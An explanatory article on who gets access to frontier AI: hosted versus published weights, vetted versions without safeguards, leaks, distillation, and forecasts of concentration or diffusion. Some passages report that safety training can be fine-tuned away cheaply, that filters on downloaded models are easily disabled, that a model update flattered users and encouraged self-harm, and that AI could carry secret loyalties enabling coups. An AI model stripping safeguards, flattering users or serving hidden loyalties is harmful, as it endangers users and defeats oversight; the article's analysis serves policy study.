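# Who gets the strongest AI: restricted access, public versions, leaks and published weights

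## What access to an AI model means

Access to an AI model means what a person or organisation can do with it: ask it questions, build it into other software, change how it behaves, or run it on private machines where nobody monitors its use. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) give some users more access than others. A schoolteacher, a bank, an approved team of security researchers and an engineer inside the company may all use the same model on different terms. Some developers also publish a model for anyone to download.

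Some people argue that companies, governments and the rich will keep the most capable AI for themselves and leave everyone else with a censored version. Others answer that models leak, rivals publish theirs, and competition forces companies to release what they have. A third group wants vetted users to have the strongest capabilities first.

### Weights and hosted models

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code that uses them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the text that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The file contains what the model learned in training, so anyone who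 has it can run the model and alter it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file takes only storage and a network connection, so a developer that wants to control a model has to control the file.

Most frontier developers offer hosted access. The user's request travels to computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that this lets the host monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or retire the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

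*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Websites that distribute models can remove a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can keep running and sharing it.

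A government can also overrule a host on who may use its models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer, according to a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). It had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). An order like this could not have disabled copies on private computers.

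Even when a developer hosts a model on its own servers, a rival can collect the model's answers and use them for distillation. This means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

### From the free app to internal use

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and noted a tension across them between concentrating power and reducing risk. The table below shows roughly how that range looks to the person using a model, rather than to the developer releasing it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves.

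| Kind of access | What the user gets | Inspect the weights | Fine-tune | Remove safeguards | Run privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app | Chat with the model, usually under tight limits | No | No | No | No |
| Paid app | Higher limits, often a stronger model | No | No | No | No |
| API | Requests sent by the user's own software | No | Sometimes, on the host's computers | No, though fine-tuning can weaken refusals | No |
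| Vetted access | A hosted model with fewer safeguards, for approved users | Rarely | Sometimes | Only those the developer lifts | No |
| Downloaded weights | A copy of the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Internal use | The developer's own models, released or not | Yes, for authorised staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another. Through an API, a company can put a model inside its own product or run thousands of requests unattended, which an app does not allow. But the customer still sees only what goes in and what comes out. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that turns input text into output text through a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and extra processing steps.

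Auditors call this black-box access, and they call full access to the weights and internal computations white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to inspecting every component as well. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a way for outsiders to run any tests they like on a model's internals through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, but ordinary customers do not get this kind of access.

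Hosted use is also less private than running a program on one's own computer. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days. For organisations that cannot accept this, Anthropic announced an option to store the monitoring records in cloud systems that the customer controls, available in phases from autumn 2026. Automated monitoring continues with this option.

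Vetted access changes what the model will help with and usually little else. The public version, which any customer can use, has the full set of safeguards. An approved laboratory may get answers that the public version withholds, but the model stays on the host's computers and the host can end the arrangement. The developer's own staff may also work with internal models that no customer can buy, and with versions that lack the usual refusals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls versions without these refusals "helpful-only" and discusses letting outside evaluators query them, since refusals can hide what a model can do.

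The table orders access by how much control users have over a model, not by how capable the model is. Someone who downloads weights can do more to a model than a vetted user can, but the model is usually weaker, because closed models are on average more capable than published ones. A hospital might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it can keep on its own premises, while a team looking for flaws in banking software might prefer a stronger one. An argument about who has "the best AI" can go wrong if one side means control and the other means ability.

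### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open-source" is a stricter term, though people often use it for open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. For users to have those freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share if it describes them fully.

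Most well-known "open" models are only partly open. Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its weights under a permissive licence, with extensive documentation of its methods but without its training data (Stanley 2025, *Open vs. Closed*). An outsider can run and modify either company's models but cannot repeat the training or check what went into it.

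Who can use powerful AI depends mostly on who has access to the weights. Licences restrain people less than their wording suggests. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

### Two layers of safeguards

Safeguards block some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, and this training becomes part of the weights. Separate software, often a smaller model called a classifier, also checks the user's request or the model's answer. If it detects a forbidden topic, it can stop the exchange or hand the request to a less capable model.

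Since the outer layer of safeguards is not in the weights, a host can switch it on for one customer and off for another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable and, with some safeguards lifted, to approved organisations as Claude Mythos. Anthropic therefore does not have to train a second, less capable model for the public.

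Neither filters nor trained refusals hold up well once someone has downloaded the weights. Filters run only if the person operating the model chooses to run them, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Trained refusals take a little work to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Developers have looked for ways to make refusals resist removal, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these protections.

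Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals of a hosted model. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites their result as part of its case against restricting published weights. The paper is right about the vulnerability, but a host keeps more control than the publisher of a downloaded file, because a host that notices such an attack can close the account and withdraw the altered model.

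Fine-tuning also serves users who dislike a developer's choices. Stanley, who works on technology at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search company that fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship the Chinese government requires. An outsider can try this on a closed model only if the developer offers fine-tuning, and the altered model stays on the host's computers. Fine-tuning is less effective at teaching a model what it never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as models with protections added after training. A developer could therefore publish weights and still withhold some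 abilities, though the model would be somewhat less useful to legitimate biologists.

### Five claims inside the monopoly claim

The prediction that a few will keep the strongest AI for themselves combines five claims that can be tested separately, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a company might withhold its best model for a month while a competitor publishes one nearly as good, or it might offer its best model to everyone at a price few can afford.

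1. Developers withhold their best models. The comparison here is between the strongest model that staff or approved partners use and the strongest that an ordinary customer can buy on the same day. Some delay is unavoidable, since a company has to test a model before selling it. Staged release, in which a small group gets a model first and wider groups follow, also counts as withholding for as long as it lasts.

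2. The gap lasts, or grows. The measure is the head start: the time between one group's first use of a capability and another group's. A single long delay would not establish a trend, so the record has to cover several generations of models. Months are also an imperfect unit. If models improve faster each year, a head start that stays at three months covers a larger difference in ability.

3. The public version is much weaker. With two products built on one set of weights, the public version may match the restricted one on most work and fall far behind on a few subjects. An average score would hide this. The useful evidence is which requests the safeguards block, how often they catch harmless ones, and how well the public version does on everything else.

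4. Wealth and power decide who gets in. Price can exclude people, and so can selection. A vetting scheme might admit a small university laboratory because of its work, or admit only large companies and government agencies. Published weights have their own barrier, because a free file is of little use to someone who cannot pay for the hardware to run it.

5. Nothing outside the leading companies comes close. This depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and on whether outsiders can shorten the distance by distillation or by getting hold of a leak, meaning weights that someone has published without authorisation. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is an access breach, and it gives an outsider much less: the host can shut the intruder out, and the weights stay where they were.

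## The view that a few will keep the strongest AI

In June 2023, the argument that AI would end up in few hands rested mainly on money. In the essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders put the computing cost of one competitive training run at more than $100 million and noted that a handful of companies employed most of the people with the skills to do it. They expected little from funding start-ups, because start-ups rent their computers and models from the large companies and often end up being bought by them. They wanted the US government to build its own models. A month later, the AI safety rules that governments were considering became a second reason to expect that few would control AI.

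### Howard's warning about full access

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models, and possibly a licence to build them. Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, pointed out that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. If a regulator insists on that guarantee, the developer has to withhold the model itself from everyone and offer the public only a narrow service, such as a chat window.

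People inside the company would still have the whole model, and Howard thought that studying and altering it would let them build the next one faster than anyone outside. Companies would also use data from their users to improve their services, which would attract more users and bring in more data. He thought a licensing board would make matters worse, because it would decide who may build the technology and established companies would try to capture the board.

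He expected some of the people left out to steal the weights, or to bribe or blackmail staff to get them. Others would spend the $100 million or so to build their own model, or look for jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled the existing ones. His "haves" therefore include big companies, organised crime and anyone whose friends will pass on a copy. The "have-nots" are the people who can use AI only through the official service.

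Howard's prediction differs from a lasting monopoly, because he wrote in the same essay that nobody can control the spread of models. If that is right, the group with privileged access keeps growing. He feared a society with extreme differences in power and a violent struggle to undo them. His argument assumes that AI will become an overwhelmingly powerful technology. If it never does, he thought, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and help some companies capture their regulator.

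The argument's weak point is that it treats safety as all or nothing. A developer that accepts some risk can sell a filtered model that does nearly everything the full one does. The insider's advantage is then limited to what the filters block and the ability to alter the weights. That advantage could still be large, but its size has to be measured and can't be inferred from the impossibility of guaranteeing safety.

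### The Mythos forecast and the replies to it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a fixed set of companies so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic wrote in the document accompanying the model that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities".

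Some people who followed the announcement concluded that the era of public access to the best AI models had ended. The boldest forecast to circulate online that spring was that it will probably never return. Under this forecast, ordinary customers will one day have a model as strong as Mythos, but insiders will have a stronger one by then. There could be a brief exception if a developer with a very different policy takes the lead.

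In the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies trained their best models in order to sell them, and anyone with a few dollars could use them. People who hold this view took Project Glasswing as a sign that leading companies would now want strict controls on any model above a certain level of capability, and models keep getting more capable. OpenAI and Google have policies broadly like Anthropic's, so neither seemed likely to sell unrestricted access to the kind of model Anthropic held back. The gap between what companies can train and what customers can use should then widen. The programme was defensive, but well-protected computers are an advantage in a conflict even to a side that says it will never attack.

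One person who shared the worry described how a company might exploit such a gap. Suppose it has a model that can run a technology start-up almost unaided, and everyone else has something much weaker. Without having to sell the model, the company could recruit founders, back dozens of start-ups across the economy and demand a very large share of each, since a start-up without the model could not compete.

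Critics answered that developers had withheld models before. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse and released it later that year. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E also began with restricted access, and comparable systems later became easy to get. The forecaster replied that the claim concerned only the period since ChatGPT. The claim describes that period fairly, but less than three and a half years of open sale is a short record for judging a change permanent.

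Another reply was that the public had never really had the best model, because companies always had better ones inside, including versions without the usual refusals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their unreleased systems, gives some evidence for this. It notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI said it spent those six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development, work that a company does on a product it means to sell. Anthropic, by contrast, announced a finished model, Mythos Preview, let selected outsiders use it, and said it had no plan to offer that model to everyone else.

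Several people suspected that holding back the model was marketing. They argued that a company slightly ahead of its rivals loses little by doing so, and that "too powerful to sell" is a good advertisement. They added that the flaws Anthropic had publicised were of familiar kinds, and that cheaper models could find many such flaws if run on enough code. Others thought this missed the point, because the claimed advance was in turning a flaw into a working attack and combining several flaws in a single attack.

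Later measurements support the second group. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, cites a test of this kind of ability on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable public model, scored 38.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Anthropic was withholding a level of ability that its customers could not get elsewhere, though it may well have welcomed the publicity too.

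### Coups, countries and control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why exclusive access might matter even if it were brief. Anyone seizing a state by force has always needed many other people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work. The paper describes three dangers. One is that senior people in an AI company or a government obtain sole use of superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup. The other two are AI systems openly loyal to a leader and systems with secret loyalties.

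Part of their remedy is to share the strongest systems among several parties, which is much less than Howard asked for. A coup would be harder if a legislature, the courts, several government agencies and competing companies all had the same model, but an ordinary citizen might still have only the filtered version. The coup argument also depends on a much larger gap in capability than the commercial argument does, because a model that is somewhat better at finding software flaws does not replace an army.

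Secrecy would make a large gap more dangerous, because people cannot prepare for a system they do not know exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes this point about models used only inside the companies that developed them. But governments are unlikely to let a company keep such a system to itself for long. One researcher at a frontier company told interviewers that the FBI would raid a developer that tried to do so. The company would then lose its exclusive access, but the government might keep the system for its own use.

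People in other countries have a more immediate worry. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, an essay from spring 2026, observes that foreign governments and companies looked down the list of Mythos partners and found a limited selection of US corporations. OpenAI then limited the release of its own cybersecurity model as well. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects this to become normal for three reasons that reinforce each other:

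- Developers fear misuse, theft of weights, and distillation by competitors before a model has earned back its research costs.
- Computing is scarce, so every new customer competes with existing ones for the same chips.
- Once the US government has a formal say over releases, it will sooner or later use access as leverage in disputes about trade or security.

Leicht predicts that new models will be released in stages. US security agencies might see a new model first, then approved defenders, most of them American, then companies that have passed strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, probably through a chatbot or coding tool with tight limits on use. By the time public access was close to unlimited, the first groups would already have the next model, so the public would eventually get every model but never have the newest.

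Whether that is a disaster depends on how much it matters to have the best model rather than a good one. A bank whose attackers have the newest model could lose a lot of money if it has to wait a few months for the same model, while a ministry translating documents can use last year's. Leicht believes that competition among companies, and between attackers and defenders, will make the best model necessary for many purposes, and the forecast that countries will divide into haves and have-nots depends on that belief. Leicht also thinks a country can bargain for earlier access, for example by offering American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a guarantee.

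*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (29 June 2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, focuses more on who makes the decisions. It argues that when a company and a few federal agencies choose who may use a model, they also gain influence over everyone who depends on it, and the government can use a tool meant for safety to punish a company that has displeased it. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* likewise finds that companies' freedom to release models increasingly depends on the executive branch's discretion.

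The Stimson essay also argues that restricting models takes attention and money from repairing vulnerable software. While Washington was setting up federal screening of new models, the administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the agency responsible for the country's cyber defences. Yet the essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and it expects a widely available open model with the same abilities within a year. If so, any single restriction concentrates power only briefly. The lasting harm would come if companies and officials grew used to deciding who gets access and a less scrupulous company took advantage of that precedent.

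### What the argument assumes

All these versions begin with a small number of developers, and high costs partly explain why there are so few. But a company that has spent heavily on a model needs to earn the money back. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. The most common reason for expecting a public release was financial pressure, which came up in 10 interviews. A start-up founder pointed out that companies trying to raise another $20 billion every year have to show their investors growing revenue.

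Writers who expect concentration disagree about running costs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* draws on the standard account, in which a model is expensive to train but costs only a few cents per question to run. The leading company can then serve an enormous market and smaller rivals fall away, leaving a monopoly whose product everybody can buy. Leicht's argument instead depends on running costs so high that the developer has to choose among customers. Falling prices do not settle the dispute because, as Leicht notes, they make last year's abilities cheap without making this year's best model any cheaper than its predecessor was.

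This view also requires the few leading developers to behave alike. OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model shortly after Anthropic restricted Mythos, which is good evidence that they sometimes do. But nothing obliges them to continue, and a company in second place has the most to gain from selling what the leader withholds. A developer with a different policy would matter only if its models were close to the strongest, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier.

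Safety concerns can justify permanently withholding the best model from the public only if each generation brings some new danger before defenders have dealt with the last one. This is quite possible, and Leicht expects biological risks to take longer to fix than software flaws. But the developer must also be unable to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, and Anthropic was already planning to try to separate them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the announcement, which gives the company's "eventual goal" as letting users deploy models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, called the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

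Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on 9 June, according to the Stimson Center. Whether the forecast holds therefore depends on whether a filtered model counts as the best model of the day. The forecaster had said in advance that a weakened public version alongside a full private one would fit the trend. A security researcher would probably agree, but a novelist might never notice the difference between the two versions.

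The remaining assumption is that a developer's lead grows when it uses a model internally. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The most common reason for expecting companies to keep them, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling them would help competitors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recruited through personal referrals, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the totals.

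The possible gains are large. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which a company goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company can give an internal system sensitive data and tools that it would not give a customer access to, so even the same model is more useful inside the company than outside.

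OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because computing and the tasks hardest to automate limit it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks connected with running models.

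Internal use speeds up research, though nobody has measured well by how much. It widens a company's lead only if rivals lack the same help. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher rose along with the use of Codex, a coding agent that the company also sells, and its main competitors have their own agents. The gain that rivals don't share comes from whatever the internal model can do beyond those products, and from having enough chips to run it on a large scale.

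A company could eventually have a reason unrelated to safety to withhold a model, which is that it wants those chips for its own research. In ten of the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, the point came up that computing used to serve customers is unavailable for research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If that became true on a large scale, the computing needed to sell access to the best model would be worth more to the company than customers were willing to pay. Another interviewee expected companies to keep the large model for internal use and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would see their products improve every few months but would be unable to tell how much better the original was.

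## The view that capability spreads whatever its makers intend

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the money customers would have paid for it, and its advantage lasts only until a rival sells or publishes something close. For these two reasons, some people doubt that a monopoly can last. Their argument does not depend on any developer wanting its models to spread.

### Four ways that ability spreads

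Competition pushes developers to sell. Suppose three companies have similar chips and staff, and one keeps its new model for internal use. The other two sell theirs and spend the revenue on training the next ones, while the first has to persuade investors to keep funding a product without customers. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that spending on computing can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, as it has so far.

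*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States has not opened a durable lead over China in AI ability, although it has about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The pressure to sell would weaken if the leading companies all held back together, or if a government paid for the training.

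The cost of reaching a given ability also falls every year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods alone cut the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost less than $3 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A second estimation method gave ninefold, with a range from three to forty, so the pace is very uncertain.

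Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes a much wider range from the research group Epoch AI, from 9-fold to 900-fold. The ranges differ partly because Epoch measured the price per unit of text, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of completing the whole test. Newer models write out much more reasoning before they answer, which offsets some of the fall in price per unit.

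Companies behind the leader have a reason to publish their weights. A company in fourth place cannot charge much for its model while better ones are on sale. If it gives the model away, other people write tools for it, fix its faults and adapt it to their own trades, and the company can use their work in its own products. Other firms can also run the model and sell access to it. Because they all offer the same model, they compete on price, which falls towards the cost of the hardware. The leader then can't charge much for any job the free model does well enough. But a publisher that took the lead might stop publishing, because it would then have a model worth charging for.

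Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, cites as a precedent Linux, the free operating system that displaced Solaris and other commercial systems on servers. He recalls administrators insisting that only proprietary software could be secure. The comparison overstates the case for open models, because volunteers could improve Linux a few lines at a time on ordinary computers, while each new generation of a model requires somebody to pay for a large training run.

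Finally, rivals can copy a model's capabilities. Anyone who can question a model can collect its answers for distillation, although developers can prevent this by not letting outsiders use the model at all. Thieves may also get hold of the weights. Methods can spread even when developers don't publish them. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that after developers stopped publishing such details, improvements spread mainly through employees who moved to other companies.

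### "We have no moat"

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, set out much of this case in a memo that circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy that May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that protects a company from its competitors, and that people working on open models were overtaking both.

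The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked a month before he wrote. Hobbyists were already adapting it with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. Each adaptation cost about $100. One university team trained a chatbot called Vicuna for $300, using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Researchers at Berkeley then compared their model, Koala, with ChatGPT, and in more than half of the comparisons people either preferred Koala or had no preference.

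Sernau was largely right about how capability would spread. Cheap fine-tuning and training on other models' outputs both became common. He advised Google to publish small models and give up some control, and even OpenAI later published one, gpt-oss-120b.

He was wrong about who would lead. He expected that open models would eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its policy, and that small models people could improve quickly would beat giant ones. In 2026 the strongest models are still closed, and open-weight models are a few months behind. The cost of running frontier models has also risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose three- to eighteenfold a year on standard tests, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In their data for November 2025, open-weight models gave the best value at low and medium cost, but closed models mostly had the lowest error rates.

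The memo's best-known prediction was that people would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were comparable in quality. This has hardly been tested at the top of the market, where free models have not been comparable and customers have kept paying for better ones. Sernau also called Meta the clear winner because outsiders were building on its model. But they did not all stay with Meta, and by 2025 Perplexity was adapting DeepSeek's R1.

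The chatbot comparisons probably helped mislead him. Once two models both answer everyday questions decently, a user has little reason to prefer either, even if only one can also write a large program.

### Tanks and muskets

In his October 1945 article *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell proposed that expensive weapons favour despotism and cheap ones give ordinary people a chance. Only a few industrial states could build tanks and bombers, while almost anybody could make a musket. He thought the most urgent question about the atomic bomb was how hard it was to make.

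Stanley asked the same question about language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union in August 2025. ChatGPT had looked to him like a tank when it appeared, but he now saw reasons to hope for a musket. He named three things to watch: whether training remains a vast project that few can afford, whether people can run the models they want on their own machines, and whether open models continue to thrive. He feared a monopoly even if AI improved only slowly. A monopolist could decide which biases to correct, watch what people asked, and shut out anyone it disliked, as card companies have done to businesses and journalists.

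Stanley's hope rested partly on signs that larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements. In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025), he noted that the later stages of training, which turn a general model into a useful one, cost tens of millions of dollars, a sum within reach of many organisations. He also saw that longer reasoning would make models more expensive to run and so favour companies with the most computers. That second trend has continued, and the apparent levelling-off did not stop progress. The best systems of 2026 complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, while those of 2023 managed tasks lasting seconds, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

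The comparison is imperfect because a second tank costs about as much as the first, while a second copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. A single publisher or thief can therefore make an expensive model available to everyone with the hardware to run it. But Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a newer model may counter an older one.

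### Yesterday's best model and today's

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writes that open models have reached frontier performance while the cost of running models approaches zero. This combines two claims. The evidence is strong that everybody eventually gets a model as good as yesterday's best, but the record since 2023 mostly contradicts the claim that everybody gets today's best. Grogan does not expect all AI to spread, and predicts that governments will develop classified systems permanently separate from the commercial ones.

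The same improvement in methods can spread old abilities and help the leader stay ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguished an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone reach a higher level with the resources they have. Pilz and colleagues applied the distinction to computing. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with a new ability. As methods improve, a smaller company can afford to train one, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large company has used the same improvements to build something better. If it also increases its spending faster than the others, its lead in performance can grow while its old abilities spread.

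The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument with the standard relation between computing and a model's error in predicting text:

L = L₀ + A · C⁻ᵅ

Here L is the error, C is the effective amount of computing, L₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants fitted to past models. With the fitted α of 0.155, ten times as much computing removes about 30 percent of the remaining error above L₀. A developer with a fixed budget still gets nearly four times as much effective computing each year from cheaper chips and better methods. A leader who also increases spending 3.6-fold each year gets about fourteen times as much.

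The leading model and the fixed-budget model both approach the same floor, L₀, but the leading model gets near it first. The gap between them widens, peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was enough for a leading model, and then closes. With an older estimate of α, the peak comes after about ten years. The authors doubt that the result applies to models that learn from their own attempts rather than from human text, because such models can acquire skills the text does not contain.

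Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, show that the conclusion also depends on what the user values. If a measure has a maximum, the gap on it must eventually close. A cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program, though it still helps against other chess programs.

On long tasks, the size of the gap between two models depends heavily on how it is measured. If every step of a job must succeed, a model that fails on 2 percent of steps has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps in a row, while one that fails on 1 percent has the same chance of finishing about 69. A person who checks every step will barely notice the difference, but a company that leaves the model to work alone can give it jobs twice as long. In winner-take-all contests, such as bidding for a single contract, even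 a tiny advantage can be enough to win.

### Whether a lag of months matters

At the present pace of progress, being four months behind the best models is a modest handicap, but it could become a severe one if AI takes over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that whoever first automates this research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one, because each improved system would help build the next one faster.

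The leader's advantage could grow even if the follower went through exactly the same stages a few months later, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains. If ability doubles once a year, a leader who is six months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same six months contain more doublings, and the ratio keeps growing.

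Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, find some evidence that progress could accelerate in this way. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Historical data also suggest that, after full automation, the growing workforce of AI researchers would more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A four-month lag would then amount to more than three years of progress at the present rate.

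Such an acceleration may well face other obstacles. A single large training run can take three months or more, and better software alone may not be enough if useful experiments need ever more computing as models grow. Whitfill, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a follower could use the leader's latest model to build the next one without having paid for the generations in between. This works only if the leader releases that model, and Whitfill thinks the leader is more likely to use its best models internally.

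The main reply to the objection is that a better model gives its owner power over others only if the owner puts it to use before rivals catch up, which often means running experiments, building factories and getting permits. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A leader with an advantage of a few months could therefore lose it before construction is finished.

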